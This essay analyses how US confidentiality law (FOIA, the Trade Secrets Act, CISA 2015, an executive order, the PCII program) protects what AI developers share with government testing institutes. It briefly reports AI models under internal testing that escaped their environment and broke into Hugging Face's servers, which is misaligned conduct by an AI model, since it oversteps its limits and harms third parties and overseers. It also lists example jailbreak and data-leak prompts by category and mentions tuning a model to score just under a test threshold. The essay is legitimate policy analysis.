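# What government AI institutes could borrow from other regulators' confidentiality rules

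## What do developers give government AI institutes, and what does US law protect by default?

A government AI institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models for abilities that could endanger public safety or national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Britain founded its institute in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it took its current name, which is also the title of its official NIST profile, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. According to that profile, CAISSI tests American developers' systems under voluntary agreements.

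The agreements are voluntary, so the institute sees only what a company chooses to show it, and that choice depends partly on what might happen to the material afterwards. Other parts of government have faced this problem for decades. Banks show supervisors their records, operators of power and water systems report their weak points, and drug makers submit trial data, all under confidentiality rules written for the purpose. A developer that gives CAISI a secret relies much more on its own agreement and on the general law governing every federal agency's records.

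### What a developer may hand over

Most obviously, developers give the institutes access to models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply a version with reduced or no safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, because testers have to get past these to find out what the model can do. With early access, testers learn what the company is about to launch and how good it is. The version with weakened or missing safeguards is also hazardous in itself, since anyone who obtained it could ask it for things the public version refuses.

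A second kind of material is the results of safeguard tests. A useful report on a model's defenses records which attacks got through and how, so anyone who obtained it could use it to repeat those attacks until the developer fixes the flaw. Some attacks also work on other companies' models, which one company's fix doesn't protect.

Security details are sensitive for a similar reason. They include where a company stores its model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), which employees can access them and what intrusions the company has suffered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of the June 2026 executive order on frontier AI, warns that companies joining the order's voluntary review may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to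 make a model misbehave). Architecture and training data are trade secrets in the ordinary sense, because a competitor could save a lot of money by knowing them.

Another category is AI acceleration data, a developer's internal figures on how much AI contributes to its own AI research and how fast that research is moving. These could include the time an experiment takes with and without AI help, or the share of computing power that goes to automated research. Such figures would be of little use to a hacker, but a competitor could infer the company's pace and plans from them, an investor could trade on them, and a foreign government could use them to estimate how far ahead American companies are. They are also the hardest material for an institute to get without the developer, because testers can find a model's weaknesses by testing it but can't learn from the model alone how its developer's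 research is progressing.

Some disclosures fit none of these categories because they are unplanned. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

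The public first learned of those reports from the government. On December 2, the National Security Agency called for faster encryption upgrades and cited private disclosures from AI companies, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared as investors tried to work out what the companies had found. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly backed the agency's call, so it was not a breach of confidence. Other rumors about AI and encryption were already unsettling people, but markets were reacting partly to the mere fact that the companies had told the government something. A confidentiality rule that covers only a file's contents would not protect the fact that the file exists.

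### How a disclosure can hurt the developer

A company's lawyers, asked whether to share any of this, would have at least six outcomes in mind.

- The public gets it. An agency publishes the material, or releases it to someone who asked for it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets anyone request federal records.
- A rival gets it. FOIA does not ask who is requesting or why, so a competitor can file. Staff and contractors also move between government and industry, and they take what they know with them.
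- A plaintiff gets it. Someone who sues the developer over a harm can demand relevant documents in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. A safeguard test showing that the company knew of a flaw is exactly what such a plaintiff would look for.
- An enforcement agency uses it. A consumer protection regulator or a prosecutor treats the volunteered finding as a lead.
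- The institute passes it on, to other agencies, to Congress, to a state or to a foreign partner. Some of this is built into the testing: NIST notes that evaluators from across government may take part.
- Someone steals it. The Congressional Research Service points out that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems creates a target for attackers. The custodian, meaning the public body that holds the information and answers for it, may guard it less well than the developer did.

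No single rule deals with all six. A secrecy rule limits whom the government may show information to, while a use restriction limits what the government may do with information it already holds. If a statute forbade CAISI to show a developer's safeguard results to anyone outside the federal government, that would stop the reporter and the rival, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could lawfully receive the results and open an investigation. If the statute instead barred every agency from using the results against the company that volunteered them, the FTC would have to build its case from other evidence, but the rule would not keep the results out of a newspaper. Protecting against theft takes a third kind of rule, a duty to keep the material physically and digitally secure.

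The difference matters because the default US law on company information consists almost entirely of secrecy rules.

### What happens when someone asks for the file

If a reporter asks NIST for every safeguard test that CAISI has run on one developer's latest model, FOIA requires the agency to decide within 20 working days, or 30 in unusual circumstances. Agencies run far behind these deadlines. *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, a September 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute paper by Adam Marshall, who litigates FOIA requests for journalists, reports a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year and a record backlog. At the Department of Education, a simple request took 171 days on average. A developer cannot count on this delay, because a requester who hears nothing by the deadline can go straight to court.

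Officials first search for agency records, which are documents the agency created or obtained and controls when it handles the request. If evaluators reached the model through the developer's own servers, NIST never held the weights, so it can't release them, but it does hold the evaluators' transcripts, scores and notes.

Officials then go through the records for material that falls under one of nine exemptions, and release whatever they can reasonably separate from it. Five of the nine matter for company secrets:

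- Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified to protect national defense or foreign policy.
- Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects from disclosure, so its strength is that of the other statute.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a company or other person.
- Exemption 5 covers the government's internal papers that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain, such as drafts, deliberations and legal advice.
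- Exemption 8 covers examination reports by agencies that supervise financial institutions, and an AI institute cannot invoke it.

Since 2016, FOIA has also required agencies to release even exempt material unless they reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or another law prohibits disclosure. A requester whose request is denied can appeal within the agency and then sue in federal court, where the judge reviews the decision afresh and the agency must justify what it withheld.

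### Exemption 4 after Argus Leader

Exemption 4 is the main FOIA protection for most of what a developer submits, and whether it applies depends almost entirely on the meaning of "confidential", which FOIA does not define. For 45 years most courts used a test from a 1974 case, *National Parks*. Under that test, information a company had to submit was confidential only if releasing it would make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position. Companies had to prove the harm, and both sides often used economists.

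The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store took in from food stamps, the federal benefit for poor households. A trial court ordered the release because it did not think the competitive harm would be substantial. Gorsuch (2019) wrote for a majority of six that the test had no basis in the statute's words. The majority held that information is confidential "at least where" its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The stores' figures met both conditions because the stores did not publish them and the government had long promised to keep them private (Justia, 2019).

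The words "at least" left open whether information a company keeps private is still confidential if the government has promised nothing. The Court did not need to decide this because the stores had received a promise. It also did not explain what counts as a promise.

The Justice Department, which advises agencies on FOIA, filled the gap with a short series of questions in its *Step-by-Step Guide*. An official first asks whether the company customarily keeps the information private. If it does not, Exemption 4 does not apply. If it does, the official asks whether the government gave an express or implied assurance of confidentiality. If so, the matter is settled in the company's favor. If not, the official asks whether the government indicated at the time that it would publish the information. If it did not, that favors the company. An assurance can come from a notice on an agency's website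 or from how the agency has treated similar material before, but Inside Government Contracts' *DOJ Issues New Guidance for Treatment of Confidential Information* (2019) adds that a notice can also warn companies that the agency will not keep the information confidential. Courts have moved in the same direction as the department, or further. *Multiple Post-Argus Decisions Hold No "Assurance of Confidentiality" Required* (Wolff, McCarthy and Sterling, 2021) describes several rulings that a company need not show any assurance.

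This protects developers fairly well. AI companies do keep unreleased models, security arrangements and AI acceleration data private, and a written promise of confidentiality in a testing agreement would answer the Justice Department's second question. But I expect three problems that *Argus Leader* does not resolve.

The first is the company's own public statements. A developer that has announced what share of its code AI writes can hardly claim that the figure is confidential, and many developers publish summaries of their safeguard tests.

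Exemption 4 is harder to apply to results that government evaluators produce with their own tests, because it covers information "obtained from a person" and, read literally, those results did not come from the developer. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors* (2010) a federal appeals court refused to apply Exemption 4 to details of the Federal Reserve's emergency loans, because the Reserve Banks had generated the details themselves by lending. The exemption still protects a government document that would reveal what a company submitted, so a transcript that gave away a model's architecture should be protected. Protection for a bare score on CAISI's own test is more doubtful, and the agency might have to classify the score or find another exemption.

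The 2016 harm test also partly restores the harm requirement that *Argus Leader* removed. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a dispute over drug trial records, the federal appeals court in New York held that an agency relying on Exemption 4 must foresee that disclosure would harm the submitter's commercial or financial interests. An agency might be unable to show such harm for old safeguard results on a model that the developer has since withdrawn.

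### Notice to the company, and the Trade Secrets Act

A developer can argue these points only if it knows about the request. Under Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, a company may mark material as confidential when submitting it. If someone later requests the material, the agency must generally tell the company and give it time to object. If the agency still decides to release the material, it must explain why in writing and wait a set number of days, which gives the company a chance to go to court. The order creates no enforceable rights of its own, but agencies have written its steps into their regulations.

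The company may well need that chance. In *Argus Leader*, the Department of Agriculture lost at trial and declined to appeal, so the Food Marketing Institute, the grocers' trade association, had to intervene to continue the case, as FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) recounts.

A company that goes to court to keep an agency from releasing its records relies mainly on the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905). FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. The requirement comes from the Act, which makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets or confidential business data without legal authority. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of the job. Courts read the Act as covering at least what FOIA's Exemption 4 covers. A company cannot sue under the Act directly, but the Supreme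 Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that it can challenge an agency's decision to release records as contrary to law, and can cite the Act as that law. Lawyers call this a reverse FOIA suit.

The Trade Secrets Act forbids only disclosures that the law does not authorize. Congress can authorize disclosures, and so can an agency if Congress has given it the power to make such rules. The Act also does not promise companies that their data will stay confidential. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency. For some years, the governing statute explicitly guaranteed that the agency would not disclose such data, or use it to assess a competitor's product, without Monsanto's permission. The Supreme Court held that breaking that guarantee could be a taking of property, for which the government owes compensation.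 Monsanto had no such claim for data submitted before the guarantee, and the Court rejected the idea that the Act had given it one.

### What the default leaves uncovered

Civil discovery is the largest gap. FOIA's exemptions limit what the public can demand under FOIA, but judges do not treat them as privileges in a lawsuit. Under the federal rules, a party can obtain any unprivileged material that is relevant and proportionate to the case, and the Supreme Court has said that trade secrets are not absolutely privileged. A plaintiff can ask the developer for its copies of whatever it sent CAISI and any emails about it, and can also subpoena the agency. Judges do issue protective orders, which may restrict a document to the other side's lawyers and keep it from rivals for a while. The plaintiff can still use the document against the developer, and evidence at trial is normally public.

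Sharing information can even weaken a developer's position in court. If a developer gives the institute its lawyers' analysis of a safeguard failure, most federal appeals courts would hold that the developer has waived attorney-client privilege against everyone, including future plaintiffs.

Other agencies are nearly as free to use the information. Neither FOIA nor the Trade Secrets Act contains a general ban on using a company's information against it. Passing a test result to the FTC for official purposes is not publication, and the usual legal dispute would be over whether the transfer was properly authorized. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the penalties for unlawful disclosure also apply to the receiving agency's staff, but they cover disclosure, not use. The government can also act against a developer without suing it. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration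 required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Whatever information prompted it, a developer has reason to consider that order before volunteering a worrying test result.

Under FOIA, agencies cannot use the exemptions to withhold information from Congress. Material that reaches a state agency may fall under that state's own public records law. The Trade Secrets Act punishes federal employees who disclose secrets, but it does not set the security standard for the computers that hold them. General federal information security law sets that standard, but it gives developers no claim to compensation after a breach.

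## What protects developers in the US government's AI testing today?

A developer that works with CAISI has protection from the general law on government records, its own agreement with the institute, and a June 2026 executive order. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) also protects some cybersecurity information. This statute is by far the strongest of these protections, but it leaves out much of what an AI evaluation produces, and it expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it.

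### CAISI's agreements

No law requires a developer to let CAISI test its models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, when NIST announced that it had also renegotiated earlier partnerships. The agreements cover testing before and after a model's release and allow for work in classified facilities.

NIST's announcement includes no confidentiality terms, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strictly CAISI has promised to guard what it sees. A good agreement could do a lot to protect developers by naming the staff who may see a model, keeping the tests on the developer's own servers, and setting a date for deleting transcripts.

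A confidentiality agreement can't release an agency from its duties under FOIA, and it doesn't bind a judge, Congress or an agency that never signed it. If CAISI broke such an agreement, the developer would have to persuade a court that it was a contract for which the government could owe damages, and by then the information would already have been disclosed.

Developers also have to consider who will run CAISI. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed the institute's new director in April 2026, four days into the job. In May, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the latest agreements. By November, CAISI's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). None of these accounts describes a leak of a developer's secrets, but they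 show that the people who negotiated an agreement may not be those who decide what happens to the developer's material.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2, 2026. Section 3 concerns "covered frontier models", a category that depends on how good a model is at tasks such as hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

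The order makes that access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. On paper, these requirements cover more than FOIA and the Trade Secrets Act do. The insider-risk requirements could mean vetting the evaluators and logging what they open. The requirements on use could prohibit some uses, but the order leaves those to be specified in the framework, which the White House completed by August and has not published.

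Even generous terms would give developers weaker assurance than a statute. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government or its employees. If an official passed a developer's safeguard results to a rival, the developer could not sue for a breach of the order and would have to rely on its agreement or the general law. Congress can let companies sue over a broken promise of confidentiality or make breaking it a crime.

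A president can also revoke an order at any time. President Biden signed a broad order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025. A developer that shares secrets under the current order has no guarantee that the order's terms will outlast the administration, although the government may keep the files for much longer.

An executive order also can't bind anyone outside the executive branch. It can't create protection under FOIA's Exemption 3, which requires a statute, and it can't stop a judge from making the developer hand documents to a plaintiff. Classification is a partial exception. It too rests on an executive order, but Congress wrote it into FOIA as Exemption 1 and backed it with criminal penalties. Classification could protect CAISI's file on a model, but it would not normally cover a developer's records of its own research.

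The order also leaves regulators largely free to act on what they learn. Section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models, but WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, notes that it does not address export controls. If a company volunteers its model for review and the model is designated as covered, the company has helped identify it as a candidate for regulation.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive to Anthropic that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 90 minutes, according to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the framework's text. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Protect Democracy does not allege that the directive drew on anything Anthropic had volunteered, but the order contains no explicit rule against that. Another law firm,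 Jenner & Block, advises developers in *New AI Executive Order* to insist on legal and technical protection against further dissemination before they give the government access.

### What CISA 2015 adds

Congress passed CISA 2015 because companies that spotted a hacking attempt were often reluctant to tell the government or each other, fearing lawsuits and regulators. The law protects two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a flaw in a program, a method of getting past a security control or the harm done by a break-in. A "defensive measure" is something that detects, prevents or reduces such a threat. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat.

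A company that shares either kind with the federal government under the law gets several protections that an ordinary CAISI agreement could not provide:

- Agencies must withhold the information from FOIA requesters under Exemption 3, and they have no discretion to release it. State public records laws don't reach it either.
- Sharing it does not waive attorney-client privilege, trade secret protection or any other legal protection.
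- Federal, state and local regulators may not use it to regulate the company's lawful activities, which rules out enforcement actions based on it. They may still use it to inform new cybersecurity rules, and prosecutors may use it against certain crimes, including espionage and identity theft.
- Nobody can sue a company for sharing it in accordance with the law. When the recipient is the federal government, this generally applies only if the company uses the Department of Homeland Security's system, so an email to CAISI would not qualify.

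The law protects developers from lawsuits over sharing information about a flaw, but they can still be sued over the flaw itself. If hackers stole a hospital's records through a weakness in an AI product, the hospital could sue the developer over that weakness. It could also demand the developer's internal documents about the weakness, because the law preserves existing privileges but doesn't create a new one.

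For AI evaluation, the main difficulty is in the definitions. A "security control" in the statute protects an information system or the information on it. A model's refusal to explain how to make a pathogen does neither of those things. It protects people from the answer. Read literally, the statute would divide a developer's material roughly like this:

| What the developer shares | Does it fit? |
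|---|---|
| A flaw that the model found in someone else's software | Yes. This is the central case. |
| Details of a break-in at the developer, or of the defenses around its model weights | Mostly, where they describe a threat or a measure against one. |
| A prompt that makes an AI assistant leak its user's files | Probably, because it gets past a control that protects data. |
| A prompt that makes the model give instructions for a biological weapon | Doubtful, because no information system is under threat. |
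| The model's score on a hacking test | Doubtful. The score measures an ability and does not describe a particular threat. |
| Model architecture, training data or AI acceleration data | No, unless a particular detail is needed to describe a threat. |

The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI reported should easily fall under the statute, since they are potential ways of defeating a security control. Results that government evaluators produce themselves raise the same problem here as under Exemption 4, because the statute's FOIA protection covers what a company provides. A developer could label its whole submission as cyber threat information, but if a requester sued, the label would not settle whether the submission was protected.

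### A law with an expiry date

CISA 2015 was originally due to expire on September 30, 2025, and it lapsed then for about six weeks. Congress revived it until January 30, 2026, and, after a second lapse, extended it to September 30, 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiration date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The law was still in force on December 5, 2026.

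Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). They hope to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

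If the statute lapses, it will still protect information that companies shared while it was in force. A developer that reports a software flaw on December 10 will keep that protection even if Congress does nothing, but one that reports the same flaw on December 12 will be covered only by the general law. The executive order created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House named GOLD EAGLE. According to Protect Democracy, a senior official conceded at its launch in July that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the statute's renewal.

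### How much companies shared

Strong legal protection has not guaranteed a steady flow of useful information. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general reported in September 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the department's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that participation had also fallen. In an August 2022 audit, the inspector general found that most indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them.

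The inspector general attributed the 93% drop mainly to one federal agency, which had stopped sharing because of security concerns about moving data into the system. The drop is therefore weak evidence about whether legal protection persuades companies to share. It is better evidence that a program can shrink even when its legal protections stay intact, because of how its computers connect or because a single large contributor leaves.

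The complaint about context may matter more for AI. An indicator can be as short as the internet address of a hacker's server, which another organization can block without knowing much else. A safeguard test is hard to understand without the prompts, the model version, the number of attempts and some account of the testers' goal. A system built to share short technical items would be a poor way to share all that information, even if the law covered it.

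### The Protect Democracy case

The government is relying on CISA 2015 in court to withhold records about the AI testing framework. On August 7, 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of participants, the terms of their participation and the government's legal authority. The National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days. Protect Democracy sued on September 1, in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*.

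Two weeks later it narrowed the request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms that AI companies received for joining GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of what followed. On October 30 the government sent a letter and an index of the 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and adds that it came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

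The index lists the following:

- The framework itself, seven pages dated July 31, 2026. The government withheld it under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order from May 24, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority. It withheld this under Exemption 5.
- 28 records, totaling 46 pages, that tell AI companies which trusted partners may have early access to a model. All but one are emails. The government withheld them under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4, explaining that the names derive from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted.

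It lists no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms. No court ruling on the exemptions had been reported by early December 2026.

The Exemption 4 claim for the partner list looks much stronger than some of the others, because companies usually keep their customer lists private. An email that repeats names from such a list would reveal what the company submitted, even though a government official wrote it.

Exemption 3 is harder to justify. CISA 2015 protects indicators and defensive measures that someone shared with the government, but the government wrote the framework itself, and a customer list does not obviously describe a cyber threat. The government might argue that early access for trusted partners is a defensive measure, because they use the model to find and fix their own flaws, and that the list and the framework are both part of it. If a judge accepted this broad reading, developers could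 claim the statute's protection for far more of what they give CAISI. A narrow ruling would confirm that the statute does not protect most of an evaluation file.

The claim that the framework is classified will also need explaining. In August a White House official defended keeping it from the public but implied that it was unclassified, according to a news report that Protect Democracy quotes. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, but only under special rules that require a senior official's personal involvement. Alternatively, the framework may have contained classified passages all along, and the official may have been speaking loosely.

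Exemption 5's protection for deliberations covers advice given before a decision, and the framework is apparently the decision. The government may have a better argument under the exemption's protection for some presidential communications, which can include final ones. But Exemption 5 is for the government's internal papers, and Protect Democracy says officials have already shown the framework to selected AI companies.

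The case so far is mildly reassuring for developers. When a request touched their customer lists, the government defended the lists with every exemption it could plausibly cite. But the government has not yet shown that those defenses hold up in court. Developers would learn little from a government win based only on Exemption 1, because most of what they submit will never be classified.

### Should the framework itself be secret?

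The security case for secrecy is strongest for the tests that determine which models the framework covers. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. A foreign government that knew the tests could learn which kinds of hacking American officials worry about and, more usefully, which ones they don't check for. Protect Democracy accepts this point and has not asked for the classified tests. The case for hiding the names of trusted partners is also reasonable. Each of them may have early access to a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers, and a thief would look for the partner with the worst security.

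The harm in publishing the procedure is much less clear. One critic quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) similarly accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees none to hide how the program works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own FOIA request and told the outlet that "final agency decisions like this are textbook public records."

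*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, argues in part that the executive branch is deciding which companies may release products and which customers get them, and that no outsider can check whether it plays favorites. A company left off the list of trusted partners can't know why. Congress has to decide whether to renew CISA 2015 without seeing how the administration is using it.

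Protect Democracy also argues that secrecy about what the government tests for hinders safety research. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day. But none of the people working on fixes could find out whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure. The episode suggests that a company can publish a good deal about a serious security failure within weeks, but it doesn't show that the government could safely publish everything in its framework.

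The government could probably black out any thresholds and names in a seven-page procedure and release the rest. It says that no part can be separated, which is hard to believe of the passages that matter most to developers. A clause requiring evaluators to delete a model's outputs after 30 days, or barring regulators from seeing them, would do little to help a hacker. Releasing it would show companies that have not yet joined what protection they could expect, and would let outsiders notice if a later version weakened the clause.

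The same dispute has spread to CAISI's results. In June 2026 the administration told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. That month Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He agreed that the security risks were real, including theft by foreign adversaries, but asked that CAISI be free to publish where possible. He pointed to its public reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had helped American businesses decide what to avoid. In November the institute was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The pause keeps developers' test results out of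 the news for now, but officials could reverse it, and a developer that objected would again have to rely on its agreement and the general law.

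## How does the critical infrastructure program protect what companies volunteer?

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 offers several of the same protections as CISA 2015 and does not expire. Congress wrote it for the owners of infrastructure such as power grids, water systems and telephone networks, who knew their own weak points and were reluctant to describe them to the government. Information that these companies volunteer becomes Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) if officials accept it. The Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, also called CISA, runs the program.

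The program resembles CAISI's arrangement in that participation is voluntary and many submissions describe how someone could do damage. Unlike FOIA and the Trade Secrets Act, the Act combines a secrecy rule with limits on how the information can be used. These features don't settle whether an AI developer could use the program as it stands.

### Why Congress passed the Act

In 2002 the White House proposed a Department of Homeland Security, whose duties would include assessing weak points in the country's infrastructure. Private companies own a large share of that infrastructure, so the department would need their help. *Homeland Security Act of 2002* (Stevens, 2003), a Congressional Research Service report, describes why industry told Congress it was reluctant to share information. Companies worried that FOIA or a state records law would expose their reports to the public and to competitors.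 They also feared lawsuits, for instance if they reported a suspected equipment fault before anyone had verified it, and they wanted protection from antitrust law when they shared information about vulnerabilities.

Civil liberties and open-government groups answered that Exemption 4 already protected confidential business information. They had a good point about FOIA, because in 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington had ruled that volunteered information was exempt if the company did not customarily release it, which was much easier to show than competitive harm. But Exemption 4 did not limit the use of that information in lawsuits or by regulators, and the Act made its larger change there.

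The White House asked only for a short FOIA exemption. A House committee added limits on using the information in lawsuits, criminal penalties for leaks and protection from state records laws. A Senate committee approved a narrower bill with no civil immunity or criminal penalties. That bill still let an agency release a record if it had also received the record independently. The full Senate never considered it. Congress adopted the House text word for word as part of the much larger Homeland Security Act. It passed the Act quickly and, according to Stevens, with relatively little focus on the FOIA provisions.

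### How a submission becomes PCII

Suppose a company that runs a dam hires engineers to test its security, they find that an intruder could open the floodgates over the internet, and the company decides to tell the government. The rules for protecting what it shares are in sections 671 to 674 of title 6 of the U.S. Code (2024) and in part 29 of title 6 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information*.

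The engineers' report has to qualify as critical infrastructure information, which means it must be "not customarily in the public domain" and relate to the security of critical infrastructure or of a system that supports it. Critical infrastructure means systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Critical infrastructure information includes information about attacks and threatened attacks, the infrastructure's ability to resist them, and past operational problems related to them. The report fits because the definition expressly includes security testing and estimates of vulnerability.

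The company then attaches two statements. In the express statement, the company marks the information, in largely fixed wording, as submitted voluntarily and in the expectation that the Act will protect it. Without this statement, none of the protections apply. In the certification statement, an authorized person gives contact details, signs, and certifies that the information is not customarily public. A company can also report a problem by phone, but it must follow up in writing within 15 days, according to CISA's *Submit Critical Infrastructure Information (CII) for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) Protection*.

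The company must send the report to the PCII Program Office or to a federal employee the program manager has designated to receive such material. If the company emails it to another official, the Act does not protect that copy.

The office acknowledges a report within 30 days and assigns it a tracking number, but has no deadline for deciding whether the report qualifies as PCII. A slow review does not expose the company to a FOIA request, because the office must treat the report as PCII from the day it receives it until it makes a final decision.

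In a step called validation, officials check that the submission meets the legal requirements, but they don't have to establish that the engineers were right. If the report qualifies, the office marks it as exempt from FOIA, adds a warning about penalties and notifies the company. Officials who later write a document based on the report must mark it as PCII too, according to CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions*. This rule partly avoids the problem Exemption 4 creates for documents the government produces itself. It doesn't help with information the government found without a submission, because federal agencies cannot submit material to the program.

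If officials think the report does not qualify, they must tell the company and give it 30 days to explain or complete the paperwork. The company can withdraw the report at any time before the final decision. It can also choose in advance whether the office will keep a rejected report without protection, return it or destroy it. If the company doesn't reply, the office returns the report, or destroys it if returning it is impractical. A company that misjudges whether its information qualifies for PCII protection can therefore get it back, whereas an ordinary agency that decides a document falls outside Exemption 4 still has the document and may have to release it.

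The program manager can also speed up validation by declaring a whole type of information protected in advance. Information of that type then counts as validated when it arrives, if the company includes the express statement.

PCII status does not expire. The office can remove it only if the company asks in writing, or if the information was customarily public when the company submitted it. The report would still be PCII twenty years later, even if the dam's owner fixed the floodgates within a month.

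### What the Act protects against

The main protections are these:

- **Public records requests.** Federal agencies must withhold PCII under FOIA's Exemption 3, whether or not its release would cause harm.
- **State disclosure.** If the department gives PCII to a state or local government, that government cannot release it under its own records law. It also needs the company's written consent to pass it on, and may use it only to protect infrastructure or to pursue a crime.
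- **Civil lawsuits.** Without the company's written consent, no government body or private party may use the information "directly" in a civil action, as long as the company submitted it in good faith.
- **Other government uses.** Federal employees may not use or disclose PCII for purposes outside the Act unless the company consents in writing or an exception applies.
- **Loss of privilege.** Submitting information does not waive trade secret protection or any legal privilege that already covered it.
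- **Leaks.** A federal employee who knowingly discloses PCII without authority commits a crime, with the same maximum penalties as under the Trade Secrets Act.

The secrecy rule covers the company's identity as well as the contents of its report. The government may still use protected critical infrastructure information (PCII) to warn the public, but it must take appropriate steps to hide the source. Officials could have issued a warning like the National Security Agency's in December 2026 under these rules if they had avoided pointing to the companies behind it. Investors could still have reacted to the warning.

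The limit on regulators is weaker than it looks. Stevens read the ban on use in civil actions as not covering regulatory and enforcement actions. In the statute, the restriction on regulators comes from the general rule that federal employees may use PCII only for the Act's purposes. Those purposes are security, analysis, warning, recovery and any "other informational purpose", and an ambitious regulator could try to justify many uses under the last one.

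The department's regulation is much clearer. It forbids agencies to use PCII "directly or indirectly, for any collateral regulatory purpose" unless both the company and the program manager consent in writing. A dam safety regulator who read the engineers' report could not cite it in a penalty case and probably could not use it to choose which dams to inspect. The department could rewrite this rule within the limits of the statute, but not the FOIA exemption, which Congress put in the Act itself.

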